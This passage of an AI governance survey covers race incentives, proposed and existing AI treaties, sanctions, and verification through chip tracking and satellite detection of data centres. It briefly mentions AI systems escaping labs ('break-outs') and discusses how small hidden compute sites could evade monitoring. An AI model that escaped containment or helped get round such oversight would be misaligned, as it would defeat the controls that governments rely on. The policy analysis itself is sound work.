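When the parties think the risk is low, an agreement has to punish cheating heavily. Suppose, in the example with a 5 per cent risk, that inspectors catch only one forbidden run in five. The penalty for the racer would then have to be 44 instead of 10. States could agree in advance on sanctions of that size, such as cutting the offender off from chips and trade, but they would have to impose them before the offender wins, because afterwards it might be too powerful to punish.

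To address the problem of timing, *Agreement not to defect (alone) can mitigate loss of control risks* (Manheim, 2026) suggests that governments and companies publicly agree that anyone who gains by breaking an AI agreement should lose more than they gained. A future superintelligence would learn of this from its training data. If it broadly shared human values, it would understand treachery and might punish its makers or refuse to reward them. Building one that did not share those values would be even more foolish.

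In the example, a racer that succeeds 95 per cent of the time would hold back if it thought the system was at least 47 per cent likely to take away the whole prize. That requires a lot of confidence in a system nobody has built. A third kind of system would obey its makers and ignore what everyone else has agreed. Manheim considers this possible but thinks it would be disastrous for the makers too, since they could not trust it. This is the weakest step in his argument, because a state planning to cheat would try to build an obedient system. He claims only that the agreement would shift incentives at least marginally. It would take few resources to make, but it could not replace inspections and ordinary sanctions.

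Tan proposes sharing the winner's prize as well as imposing liability. In the stag hunt at 20 per cent, transferring 10 units of payoff from the winner to the loser would cut the confidence a state needs in its rival from 61 per cent to about 10 per cent. But a promise to share would also be hard to enforce against a state that had just won.

### Companies have the same problem and an easier solution

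Competing developers face similar choices, and two rivals may both end up taking risks that neither wanted. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) notes that Amodei called for slowing frontier AI development in September 2026, and that Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind soon supported the idea. Altman and Brockman later proposed common limits, but these would be voluntary, so every company would still have to trust the others to comply.

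Fudenberg and Koh ask when two companies that care only about profit would slow down without being forced to. In their model, safety knowledge advances at a steady speed, but the companies can move faster. If the leading company gets ahead of safety knowledge, both companies risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. They race when this risk is low, but when it is high, at least one would gain by slowing down, so an unrestrained race cannot last. In the middle range, either racing or restraint can persist, and a company that expects its rival to race will race too. Faster safety research lowers the level of risk at which restraint becomes possible, partly because the companies then give up less by waiting for safety knowledge to catch up.

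Secrecy makes restraint harder because developers use new AI systems internally before releasing them, so a rival learns late that someone has sped up. If the delay is six months and safety knowledge advances at half of a company's top speed, a company that broke the agreement could build a lead worth three months of full-speed work before its rival noticed. In the model, outside evaluators who reported on unreleased systems would make restraint possible in more cases.

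Even successful restraint between companies might leave the public with too much risk. As in Shavell's judgment-proof problem, the companies in the model lose only their profits in a disaster, so they would accept dangers that everyone else would refuse.

A government can solve the companies' problem by changing their payoffs. Suppose two companies face the payoffs in the table's 5 per cent row, where both race and each expects −2.9. If a law imposed a guaranteed penalty of 22 on any company that raced, each would do better by holding back, whatever its rival did. Both would then get 10 without incurring the penalty or needing to trust each other. A developer can therefore sincerely want a law that forbids what it is doing now. Critics cited by Fudenberg and Koh suspect another motive, since rules can also protect established companies from new competitors.

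States have no authority above them that can enforce their agreements. Emery-Xu and colleagues observe that states are notorious for breaking treaties, while companies do not have the same freedom to break rules. Even countries far behind in technology have imposed billion-dollar fines on Google. A domestic regulator can ask a court to enforce its orders, but the parties to a treaty have to punish each other, and each may hesitate if doing so would damage its own trade or start a conflict.

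Domestic law is easier to enforce than international law but covers fewer developers. A government may weaken its rules if it expects them to benefit foreign companies, an argument the French developer Mistral used when it lobbied against strict European rules. Penalties must also be large and likely enough to deter violations, and few existing laws meet that standard. Emery-Xu and colleagues add that national rules sometimes exempt security work, and that once governments see how powerful AI has become, they may try to take the lead from companies. A race between government laboratories would put the most dangerous projects beyond the reach of the regulators best able to restrain them.

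## Treaties to limit AI: what exists, what is proposed and what follows a breach

Domestic law can do little about a government that exempts its own laboratories. Only other governments can restrain those laboratories, and their main legal tool is a treaty. No treaty yet limits how capable an AI system may be. Governments have signed one convention on AI and made several looser statements. Researchers have drafted much stricter agreements, including one that would stop nearly all frontier training.

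### How a treaty binds a state

A treaty binds only the states that agree to it. A state usually takes on a treaty's duties not when it signs but when it ratifies, which means confirming its consent under its own constitution. To ratify a treaty, an American president needs the approval of two-thirds of the senators voting. The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties sets the rules for other treaties. The United States signed it in 1970 and has never ratified it, although American officials treat much of it as binding custom. A president can avoid the Senate by making an executive agreement, but the next president can withdraw from it just as easily. The United States joined the Paris climate agreement that way and has since left it, rejoined and left again.

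Countries can take a long time to pass the statutes that apply a treaty to companies. The United States ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention in April 1997, but Congress did not pass the act that applied it to American companies until eighteen months later, in October 1998. AI developers can release several new frontier models in that time.

There is no world police force, so enforcement depends on courts and other governments. The International Court of Justice can hear a case only if both states have accepted its authority. The Vienna Convention lets the other parties suspend or end a treaty after a serious breach, but doing so with a limit on AI would mean returning to the AI race. The United Nations Security Council can order sanctions or authorise force, but the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France can each veto its decisions. The Council therefore cannot act against the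 United States or China, the two leading AI powers, without that country's consent.

### What governments have signed and said

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, worked with 11 observer states to negotiate the first binding international treaty on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024. *The first international treaty on AI governance* (Meyer, 2024) reports that the European Union and ten states, including the United States and the United Kingdom, had signed it by December.

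The Council of Europe's AI convention aims to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but it exempts most of what matters for catastrophic risk. Article 3 excludes national defence and lets each state leave out activities that protect its national security. It also exempts research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. States can either apply the convention's duties to private companies or take "other appropriate measures". The convention would not cover a military laboratory training a dangerous model, and a private laboratory would probably also be exempt until it released the model.

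In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel assesses evidence and the Dialogue gives governments a place to discuss it, but neither can make binding rules. According to an opinion piece on Singapore Law Watch, UN processes are slow, but this one is valuable because every country has a seat.

A month later, more than 200 politicians, Nobel laureates and other experts called for an international agreement on "clear and verifiable red lines" by the end of 2026, according to Semafor's *World leaders demand consensus on AI safety in open letter* (2025). Opinio Juris' *The Global Risk in Trump’s AI Action Plan* (2025) supported the call. China had proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation in July 2025. A post on the international law blog Völkerrechtsblog argues that a treaty should establish this body and give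 it authority to harmonise safety standards and monitor compliance.

The United States and China have put very little in writing. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a bilateral dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The two presidents discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, reports that President Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement released after the talks contained that agreement, according to Voice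 of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026).

Neither government has described any of this as a treaty, and none of it limits what either country may build. Bessent's version would be the most important if it held, but a later government could deny that anyone had agreed to it. The incident channel is modest but more useful, because it lets the two governments ask about an escaped system before they assume an attack. Arms control often began with such measures.

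### A draft ban on superintelligence

The most detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which fears that superintelligence built with current methods could wipe out humanity. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) set out fifteen articles, with a commentary on each, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They admit that the political will for such an agreement does not exist.

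Article I forbids every party to develop superintelligence or to let anyone within its borders do so. MIRI's *Summary* explains that parties need not enforce the ban on outsiders themselves, but must not obstruct reasonable measures by others. Article II defines superintelligence as an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could prove that about an unfinished system, so the draft presumes that anyone who exceeds its limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence, whatever their stated purpose. Prosecutors would have to prove only that someone had broken a numerical limit.

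Article III would put an Executive Council in charge, with only the United States and China as its initial members. A technical body under a director-general would do the daily work. In an emergency, the director-general could tighten a threshold immediately, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it. As long as the two governments agree, this would address the difficulty of keeping thresholds up to date under domestic law.

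Article IV sets the limits. The table also shows how long a run would take on two sets of Nvidia's H100 chips. Scher and colleagues calculated the times for 16 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. The last column scales their figures to a very large data centre, assuming no loss of efficiency.

| Training compute | Rule in the draft | On 16 chips | On 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval needed | Up to 7.3 days | Up to 1.7 minutes |
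| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve | 7.3 days to 2 years | 1.7 minutes to 2.8 hours |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned, with exceptions for work such as medical technology | More than 2 years | More than 2.8 hours |

The ban starts at a tenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk and a hundredth of California's. It would have prohibited the training of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Between 50 and 100 models had passed the limit by mid-2025. People could keep using those, but the draft would ban more than 10²³ FLOP of further training on an old model.

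The two inspectors would work at the training site, and either could block a medium-sized training run. A Chinese official could therefore stop an American company's run, and an American official could do the same in China. Each would also see training code that companies now guard as a trade secret. The draft forbids inspectors to take data away, but they could remember the code they had read.

Article V would bring every cluster larger than 16 H100s into declared, monitored facilities within 120 days. Large data centres could stay in place and remain privately owned, while owners of small clusters might have to move their chips and use them remotely. Article VI would extend the monitoring to factories and let the council cap how many AI chips the world makes each year. Article VII would provide checks on what the chips are doing.

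The table shows why the size of the unmonitored cluster matters. Someone with 16 chips would need two years to reach the banned level, too slow to be practical. But if the compute needed for a given result kept falling to a third each year, then two years from now the same chips could match today's 10²⁴ FLOP model in about 81 days of training. Scher and colleagues therefore want to stop these efficiency gains too. Article VIII restricts research on better training methods for general-purpose AI, on training spread across many sites, and on more efficient AI chips. Parties may not fund, publish or teach research that the technical body has prohibited.

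The ban on publishing and teaching is the hardest part to reconcile with a free society. The commentary cites American nuclear secrecy law, under which some information is secret from the moment someone thinks of it. In 1979 the US government tried to stop *The Progressive* from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case, so the Supreme Court never decided whether that law violates free speech. AI research is also far more widespread than bomb design was. Scher and colleagues reply that few people do the work that matters. They estimate that the top companies have about 5,000 researchers, and that perhaps only hundreds are critical. Article IX would require each state to set up an agency to keep in touch with researchers and penalise forbidden work, and Article X would offer asylum to whistleblowers.

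The draft's weakest point is its voting rule. The Executive Council acts only by consensus, and under Article X it must approve any surprise inspection. If American intelligence found a hidden data centre in China, China could block both the inspection and any finding that it had cheated. Scher and colleagues partly compensate by letting the United States and China each run their own intelligence effort with full access to the technical body's information. The United States might then learn that China was cheating, but it would have no neutral ruling to show anyone else.

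Another version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, avoids this problem by letting a simple majority of a fifteen-member council order an inspection. The five permanent members of the Security Council would hold five seats and elected states the other ten, so neither superpower could block an inspection of itself with its own vote. But the superpowers may be unwilling to join on those terms, and a treaty without both of them would restrain very little.

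One of the draft's assumptions is also out of date. Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that existing models did not obviously seem capable of bringing superintelligence closer just by running. They warn that once a model can automate much of AI research, an agreement has to control how people use it as well as how they train it. AI now does a growing share of the leading developers' research, so an agreement signed today would probably need controls on use, which are more invasive.

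### Proposals that stop short of a ban

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield and colleagues, 2025) proposes a conditional treaty that would require audits above a compute threshold. Auditors would examine the model and the developer's information security and governance. An international network of AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if it judged the risks unacceptable. Existential Risk Observatory's announcement of the paper, *New AI safety treaty paper out!*, specifically includes loss of control among those risks.

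If a company wanted to train a harmless model with 10²⁶ FLOP, MIRI's draft would forbid it unless the company obtained an exception, while the conditional treaty would allow it after some delay and paperwork. If the model were dangerous but did well in its tests, MIRI's draft would prevent the training and the conditional treaty would allow it. The choice between them depends on how much one trusts the tests, and MIRI's researchers trust them very little.

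Governments would find the conditional treaty easier to accept, because they could sign it without stopping anything. Its main weakness is that it postpones the difficult decision until an institute has to halt a project worth billions of dollars, perhaps on ambiguous evidence. Most such institutes belong to governments, and a government that regards the company running the project as a national champion could press its institute to keep quiet. The treaty would need a rule for cases where two institutes disagree.

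Several international lawyers also want binding limits. Koh and Walton (2026), in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call*, argue that warnings from the heads of AI companies make international legal efforts urgent. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, argue that mutual restraint is the rational choice for both countries. In their second article, *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, they argue that independent auditors could check compliance with constraints on frontier development. However, the models of the race show that mutual restraint is rational only if both governments think the danger is high enough.

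Just Security's *A Rule-of-Law Model for Governing AI Risks* gives a legal reason for preferring a treaty to discretion. It argues that officials revise or ignore guidelines precisely when the stakes are highest, so only "public, prospective, independently enforced rules" can restrain a powerful actor against its own interest. MIRI's draft partly meets this standard because its thresholds are public and would be known in advance, but enforcement rests with the two states most likely to be suspected of a breach.

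The same article suggests a model that needs no new treaty. Laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens follow safety levels that the World Health Organization recommends and states have written into national law without a treaty obliging them to. Similar standards for AI laboratories might have prevented the summer's break-outs. Each state could adopt them on its own, and a careful developer would lose little by complying. The standards would govern how safely a company works but not what it builds inside the secure facility.

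Andrea Miotti, who heads the campaign group ControlAI, wants an outright ban instead. *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (Miotti, 2026) starts from the premise that no country has an interest in AI that could wipe out humanity. That is surely true, but a government may want superintelligence and believe its own version would be safe.

### What earlier treaties achieved

Advocates of an AI treaty usually cite arms control and the protection of the ozone layer. The four treaties in the table all have nearly universal membership, but their results differ widely.

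| Treaty, with year it took effect | Checks on compliance | Notice needed to leave | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1970 | Inspectors at declared nuclear sites | 3 months | Four more states have nuclear weapons |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1975 | None | 3 months | The Soviet Union ran a large secret programme |
| Montreal Protocol, 1989 | National reports; scientists can also measure the gases in the air | 1 year, after an initial four | Countries have phased out about 99 per cent of the listed chemicals |
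| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1997 | Inspectors at declared sites; surprise inspections on request | 90 days | Members destroyed all declared stocks, but Syria used chemical weapons after joining |

President Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Nine have them now. The Non-Proliferation Treaty probably deserves some of the credit, along with American security guarantees that gave allies less reason to build their own bombs. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty, and North Korea joined, left and then tested a bomb. Four exceptions is a fairly good result for nuclear weapons, but Scher and colleagues regard a single superintelligence built outside their agreement as comparable in danger to a mass thermonuclear exchange. If they are right, even one such exception would mean that an AI treaty had failed.

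The Non-Proliferation Treaty let the five established nuclear powers keep their weapons. An AI agreement would have to restrain the leading AI powers, so the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 and the American-Soviet START treaty of 1991 are closer precedents. Both set numerical limits below what the parties already had. The naval powers scrapped dozens of large warships under the first, and the two sides each had to phase out more than four thousand warheads under the second. Great powers have therefore accepted real cuts, although in weapons they understood well and could count.

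The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. Boris Yeltsin, as Russia's president, admitted that the Soviet Union had violated it. The United States still accuses Russia and North Korea of breaking the convention, and Russia accuses the United States of breaking it in Ukraine. The convention gives nobody the job of finding out who is right, so accusations are easy to make but don't settle the matter.

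The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a member demand a surprise inspection of any site in another member's territory, and the inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council vote to stop it. The convention's design is stronger than MIRI's draft in this respect, but no member has ever demanded such an inspection, perhaps because finding nothing would embarrass the accuser and invite a demand in return. After international investigators blamed Syria for chemical attacks, Russia used its Security Council veto in 2017 to end their mandate. The convention's members suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021.

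The Montreal Protocol is the most successful of the four, partly because of its design. It restricted trade in the listed chemicals with countries that stayed outside, which gave them an economic reason to join. Richer members paid into a fund that helped poorer ones change their factories. A two-thirds majority can tighten the limits for everybody without another round of ratification, and the parties did so repeatedly as the science improved. In 2018, scientists noticed that emissions of one banned gas were rising again. They traced much of the increase to eastern China, and the emissions then fell.

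An AI agreement could copy the Montreal Protocol's trade rule by reserving advanced chips for members, as Article VI of MIRI's draft does. The conditions that made the protocol acceptable would be harder to copy. Manufacturers soon found substitutes for the ozone-destroying chemicals that worked in refrigerators, but a government that gives up a more capable AI has no equivalent substitute.

### What can follow a breach

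Under MIRI's draft treaty, a party suspected of a violation must acknowledge a complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If the council finds a violation, it can demand more monitoring or the surrender of AI hardware, and call for sanctions. Article XII lists trade and asset restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council as steps to try before force, except in emergencies.

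Sanctions have a mixed record even against states much weaker than China or the United States. The Security Council has sanctioned North Korea since its first nuclear test in 2006, but North Korea still has nuclear weapons. Sanctions on Iran contributed to a 2015 deal that limited its nuclear programme, but the United States abandoned the deal three years later. Sanctioning China or the United States over AI would also hurt their trading partners, which include nearly every country.

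Cutting off the supply of chips is a more precise penalty, because the offender needs chips to commit the violation. Few companies make the best chips and the machines that produce them, so a coalition that included the right countries could enforce it. But it works slowly, because AI chips last a few years and an offender could keep using the ones it already had. Under the draft's assumptions, a data centre with 100,000 H100s could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about twelve days. If the accused state took five days to reply and inspectors got in 24 hours later, the data centre would already have done about fifty times the permitted amount of training.

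The low threshold leaves a margin, so a single illegal run would probably not produce superintelligence. Still, Scher and colleagues acknowledge that leaving chips in place could give others little time to react. They considered destroying the chips, which would force a cheater to rebuild an entire industry, but thought the benefits of using them safely outweighed the danger.

As a last step, if there is credible evidence that someone is building superintelligence, Article XII lets a party sabotage the project by computer, seize its chips or bomb its facilities. The article applies to parties and outsiders alike. The attacker must minimise harm to civilians, explain publicly what it is targeting and stop once the threat has gone. Other parties promise not to treat such an attack as an act of aggression.

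The commentary cites real cases of sabotage and bombing. Around 2010, the Stuxnet computer worm, reportedly created by the United States and Israel, wrecked many of Iran's uranium centrifuges. Both countries bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. The United States and Britain bombed Iraq in 1998 after it obstructed weapons inspectors. Neither Iran nor Iraq had nuclear weapons. When North Korea tested one, other countries responded with sanctions.

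Critics can therefore say that the threat fails in the case that matters most to the agreement. If China believed that the United States would never risk nuclear war over a data centre, the threat would not deter it. If the United States did strike, China might retaliate whatever it had promised in the treaty. A government under attack also could not quickly tell that the bombs were meant only for its computers.

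Defenders of the draft reply that most states that might cheat are not nuclear powers, and the threat of a strike is believable against them. Even between nuclear powers, they argue, the threat need not be certain to matter, because a government that thinks a strike is only 10 per cent likely still has to consider what it could lose. Scher and colleagues add that states will defend themselves whatever a treaty contains, so it is better to agree in advance on what would provoke an attack. They also expect leaders who understood the danger to regard an unchecked project as worse than a limited strike.

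The argument for agreeing in advance is good, since many wars have begun because one side misjudged what the other would tolerate. But it depends on both sides sharing MIRI's view of the danger. A government that breaks the agreement has probably concluded that its own project is safe, and it would see an attack on that project as simple aggression.

Another problem with Article XII is that the attacker judges the evidence for itself. The council reviews the attack afterwards by consensus, so the United States or China could veto any criticism of its own strike. In 2003 the United States and its allies invaded Iraq over weapons of mass destruction that did not exist. A secret training run would be harder to detect in photographs than a weapons factory, and a rival that wanted to destroy a data centre might be too ready to believe it was hosting one.

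The legal basis is weak too. The draft relies on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, but that article applies to a state under armed attack, and most lawyers who extend it to future attacks require them to be imminent. Training a model is not obviously an armed attack or a sign that one is imminent. A treaty also cannot take away the rights of states that never joined it, and the Charter overrides conflicting agreements. Only the Security Council could provide clear authority to use force against a state outside the treaty.

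Penalties would be more credible if they were easy to carry out. Scher and colleagues mention switches inside each country's chip clusters that would let the other side permanently disable the clusters, and chips that stop working unless several governments keep renewing their licences. Another option is to put key data centres in third countries, which could seize them. None of these requires anyone to start a war. But China and the United States would each be giving the other the power to disable much of its computing, so a false alarm or a hacker could do enormous damage. The draft leaves all three options out of its main text.

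*Treaty-Following AI* proposes making treaties harder to breach by having states build AI agents that follow instructions unless doing so would violate a designated treaty. Such an agent would refuse a general's order to hide a data centre, for example. This might help with agreements on how governments use AI, if other states could check the agents' design. But a government set on cheating could use human staff or train another agent without the restriction.

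### Leaving and loosening an agreement

States more often escape a treaty by leaving it than by violating it until they are punished. Japan gave notice in 1934 that it was ending the Washington Naval Treaty. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 under a clause that lets a country withdraw if it judges that "extraordinary events" threaten its supreme interests. North Korea used a similar clause to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, though many members do not recognise its departure.

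A state can sometimes leave a treaty that has no withdrawal clause. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, notes that the Vienna Convention generally allows this only if the parties intended to permit withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies a right to it. A state may also invoke a fundamental and unforeseen change of circumstances. For an AI treaty, he thinks the most likely such change is that a country outside the agreement gets a realistic chance of overtaking the members.

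Under MIRI's draft, a state that wants to leave must give twelve months' notice and, during that time, hand over or disable all its large chip clusters and advanced chip-making equipment. It remains subject to Article XII afterwards. These terms would remove the advantage of leaving if the state complied, but a government that leaves in order to build superintelligence is unlikely to give up its chips first.

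Finke recommends four months' notice for withdrawal. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so members could respond if an outsider suddenly began to build one. He assumes that members cannot switch off each other's chips and that they keep their promises mainly to protect their reputations. Making it too hard to leave might then encourage them to cheat. Four months is shorter than the notice period in most of the 86 agreements in a study he cites, and it would give the remaining members little time to prepare for a large rival's departure.

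An agreement can also end because it has achieved its purpose, but negotiators have rarely planned for that. Finke examined eight agreements or pairs of agreements, including those on nuclear, biological and naval weapons, climate and the ozone layer, and found none with criteria for ending on those grounds. Most could do without such criteria, because nobody expects to need smallpox weapons or ozone-destroying gases later. But many supporters of a limit on AI want powerful AI eventually, so they need a condition for relaxing the limit.

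He judges possible conditions for lifting the limits first by how accurately they track the real risk, then by how much freedom they leave states. He also considers whether everyone can tell when they are met and whether they have worked before. The conditions that are easiest to check tend to be the least accurate. A fixed date is clear, but companies could spend the wait preparing to race on the day it arrived. A period without AI accidents is also easy to understand, but it would be little evidence of how safe stronger systems are, and someone who wanted to keep the limits could cause an accident on purpose. The parties would also have to agree on how serious an incident must be to count, since one database recorded 370 in 2025.

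Progress in safety research would be a more accurate condition for relaxing the limits, but it is hard to specify in a treaty. Finke describes a test of one system's safeguards in which people spent 3,000 hours trying to extract harmful answers, and nobody succeeded on all ten questions. When the developer opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. A treaty that relied on the first result would have relaxed its limits too soon.

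MIRI's draft agreement has unlimited duration, though its commentary suggests relaxing the limits after years of success in alignment research, a scientific consensus that the methods work, and the creation of a cautious, internationally monitored AI project. Finke warns that if the limits could end only once a particular country had joined the project, that country could keep everyone under them by staying out.

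His own solution is to postpone the decision. The limits would apply for five years while a new organisation studied the problem and proposed conditions for relaxing them. The conditions would cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe damage to society, and member states would have to accept them. If they could not agree, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. He takes the idea from the Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, which committed states to research before the Montreal Protocol imposed limits. For AI, he would impose the limits first because the technology moves much faster.

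This seems sensible, because experts do not yet agree on what would make superintelligence safe. But a state that wants to race can simply reject every proposed condition and then refuse an extension. Keeping the limits in force until the parties agreed would prevent that, but would also deter states that fear they could never get out. Finke suggests a compromise in which the consent of a chosen group of members would be enough to move to the next phase.

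A compute limit would also loosen considerably in the five years before the new organisation proposed any conditions, unless the parties restricted research or kept lowering it. Finke assumes that an agreement would cap training compute and that algorithms would keep improving. If the compute needed for a given result fell to a third each year, it would fall by a factor of 243 over five years. A limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would then permit models as capable as those that needed 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP when the parties signed.

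## How compliance could be verified

A government that limits its own AI development will want evidence that its rivals are doing the same. Verification provides this evidence, and as Scher and Thiergart explain in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024), it usually works by detecting violations. A domestic regulator could use many of the same methods, but agreements between states are harder to verify because a state that cheats can use its army and secret services to hide its violations.

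Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide verification into two tasks. The first is to show that declared uses of AI chips follow the rules, which means checking that a developer trained the model it says it trained and that the model has the required properties. The second is to show that there are no large undeclared uses at known or hidden data centres, since even perfect records from every declared site would be of little use if the forbidden work were happening at a hidden one.

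Inspectors also need the evidence in time to act. If they discover a forbidden training run after someone has trained and copied the model, they have what Daley calls "information, not a warning". How much time they have depends on the number of chips, since a large site can finish in hours a run that would take a small one months.

### The physical size of a forbidden run

Suppose a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, about 40 per cent of the rated speed of Nvidia's H100. (The running times in MIRI's draft treaty assume the full rated speed, so they are about 2.5 times shorter.) Ninety days contain about 7.8 million seconds, so in that time one chip performs

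4 × 10¹⁴ × 7.8 × 10⁶ ≈ 3.1 × 10²¹ FLOP

A run of 10²⁵ FLOP therefore needs about 3,200 chips. If each chip uses 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of server and cooling power, the site draws about 4.5 megawatts. The table shows these figures at larger and smaller scales, with chips priced at the 2025 rate of $500,000 for 16.

| Training compute | Chips for a 90-day run | Power | Cost of chips | Could satellites find the site? |
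|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 320 | 0.45 MW | $10 million | Very unlikely |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 3,200 | 4.5 MW | $100 million | Not reliably |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 32,000 | 45 MW | $1 billion | Yes, unless someone hides it well |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 320,000 | 450 MW | $10 billion | Yes |

The last column follows *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), which concludes that satellites reliably find data centres above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s. The main clue is the cooling equipment, because a site of that size needs cooling towers or large chillers that look out of place on such a small building. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or a hotel. In one test, a program that searched satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. The sample was tiny, and intelligence agencies may do better than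 public researchers.

Electricity records have a similar problem. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts, few enough for investigators to examine individually. There are 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts, and the smallest of these are hard to identify from electricity use because millions of other commercial customers use about as much.

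Whether outsiders can check an agreement therefore depends largely on its threshold. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, four would ban training above a set limit, ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. A ban at 10²⁷ would be fairly easy to check from space. MIRI's draft relies so heavily on locating chips because its ban, at 10²⁴, would be harder to check that way.

A small site with 320 chips would need about two and a half years to reach 10²⁵ FLOP, which gives investigators time to hear about it. But OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, which Epoch AI estimates has the computing power of about 1,019,000 H100s, could complete a run of that size in about seven hours. An inspector who visited once a month could miss about a hundred such runs.

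Newer chips need less power for the same work. According to Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*, a Google data centre in Nebraska has the equivalent of 199,000 H100s and uses 237 megawatts for its computers. Epoch AI expects it to have the equivalent of 904,000 on 395 megawatts by 2028. At the 2028 ratio, a 90-day run of 10²⁵ FLOP would need only about 1.4 megawatts before cooling. Better algorithms reduce the power needed further. If the compute needed for a given result fell to a third each year, a model that needs a 45-megawatt site today would need only 0.45 megawatts in a little over four years, even on the same chips.

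### Is there anything to inspect?

Koonin argues that there can be no AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency, because its inspectors would have nothing to inspect. Making a nuclear weapon takes reactors or enrichment plants and rare materials, all of which leave signs that satellites, seismometers or air samples can pick up. Biological weapons are harder to detect, but companies that make DNA to order can screen for dangerous sequences, and a government planning to release a pathogen might first vaccinate its own population. Koonin finds no equivalent for AI, and writes that a "bedroom (or a bunker) can be a laboratory".

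Work by outside researchers suggests that he is wrong about the largest projects. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* follows the construction of a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia, mostly through satellite images. Epoch AI dated the start of land clearing to October 2023, and judged that buildings had begun operating when the images showed cooling fans turning and, in one case, cars parked outside. From the cooling equipment, company statements and the kinds of chip available, it estimated that by August 2026 the site had the equivalent of 81,000 H100s and used 170 megawatts. Epoch AI, a private research group, did this without Huawei's help and now covers 99 AI data centres. The largest take up to two years to build, according to its *AI data centers*, so observers can often spot one long before it trains anything.

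Daley replies similarly to the view that AI cannot be monitored, describing a large frontier run as "a reasonably visible industrial event". A bedroom could not hold 3,200 chips or supply the 4.5 megawatts they need.

Training in a bunker would be harder to detect. Satellites tend to miss training runs the size of Koonin's example, a model with 70 billion weights trained on rented machines. Training it on 15 trillion tokens would take about 2,000 chips for 90 days and draw 2.8 megawatts. Renting the machines would leave billing records with the cloud provider, which a company would find hard to hide from its own government. But a government that wanted to cheat could tell its cloud providers not to disclose them.

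Koonin is also right that seeing a building does not reveal what its chips are computing. Epoch AI can estimate the Horinger site's computing capacity, but it cannot tell from the images whether the chips are training a model or answering customers' questions. To find out, a verifier needs access to the site, or at least data from inside it.

### Finding the chips

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates the readiness of 20 ways to monitor and control AI hardware. "Near-term" in the table means a method needs engineering but no fundamental research. The last row draws on Baker and colleagues.

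| Method | What it can show | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | Where new chips go | Near-term |
| Remote location checks | Roughly where a chip is | Near-term |
| Inspection | How many chips a declared site has | Ready |
| Workload classification | Whether chips are training a model | Ready if the owner cooperates |
| Re-computation | Whether a site's records are true | Needs research |
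| Network limits | That chips cannot join a large training run | Near-term outside the chip, speculative inside it |
| On-chip attestation | Which software a chip is running | Needs research to withstand a hostile state |
| Whistleblowers, interviews, intelligence | Whether a secret project exists | Ready, with uncertain results |

Ansari notes that the methods a treaty needs most are the least mature. The methods that work today mostly count things or depend on the owner being honest.

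Scher and Thiergart would concentrate on tracking chips instead of searching for secret data centres, partly because developers are getting better at spreading one training run over many sites. Tracking is easier because the supply chain depends on TSMC, ASML and only three makers of the fast memory that AI chips need. A registry would give each chip an identity at the factory, then record its testing, packaging, sale and installation. Inspectors could compare the factory's output with the number of chips installed and ask about any missing chips.

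The registry would not cover chips sold before it started. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They think more research could identify the owners of many of the other 4.5 million, leaving around a million unaccounted for. A hidden run of 10²⁵ FLOP would need 0.3 per cent of that million. Knowing who owns a chip doesn't always reveal where it is.

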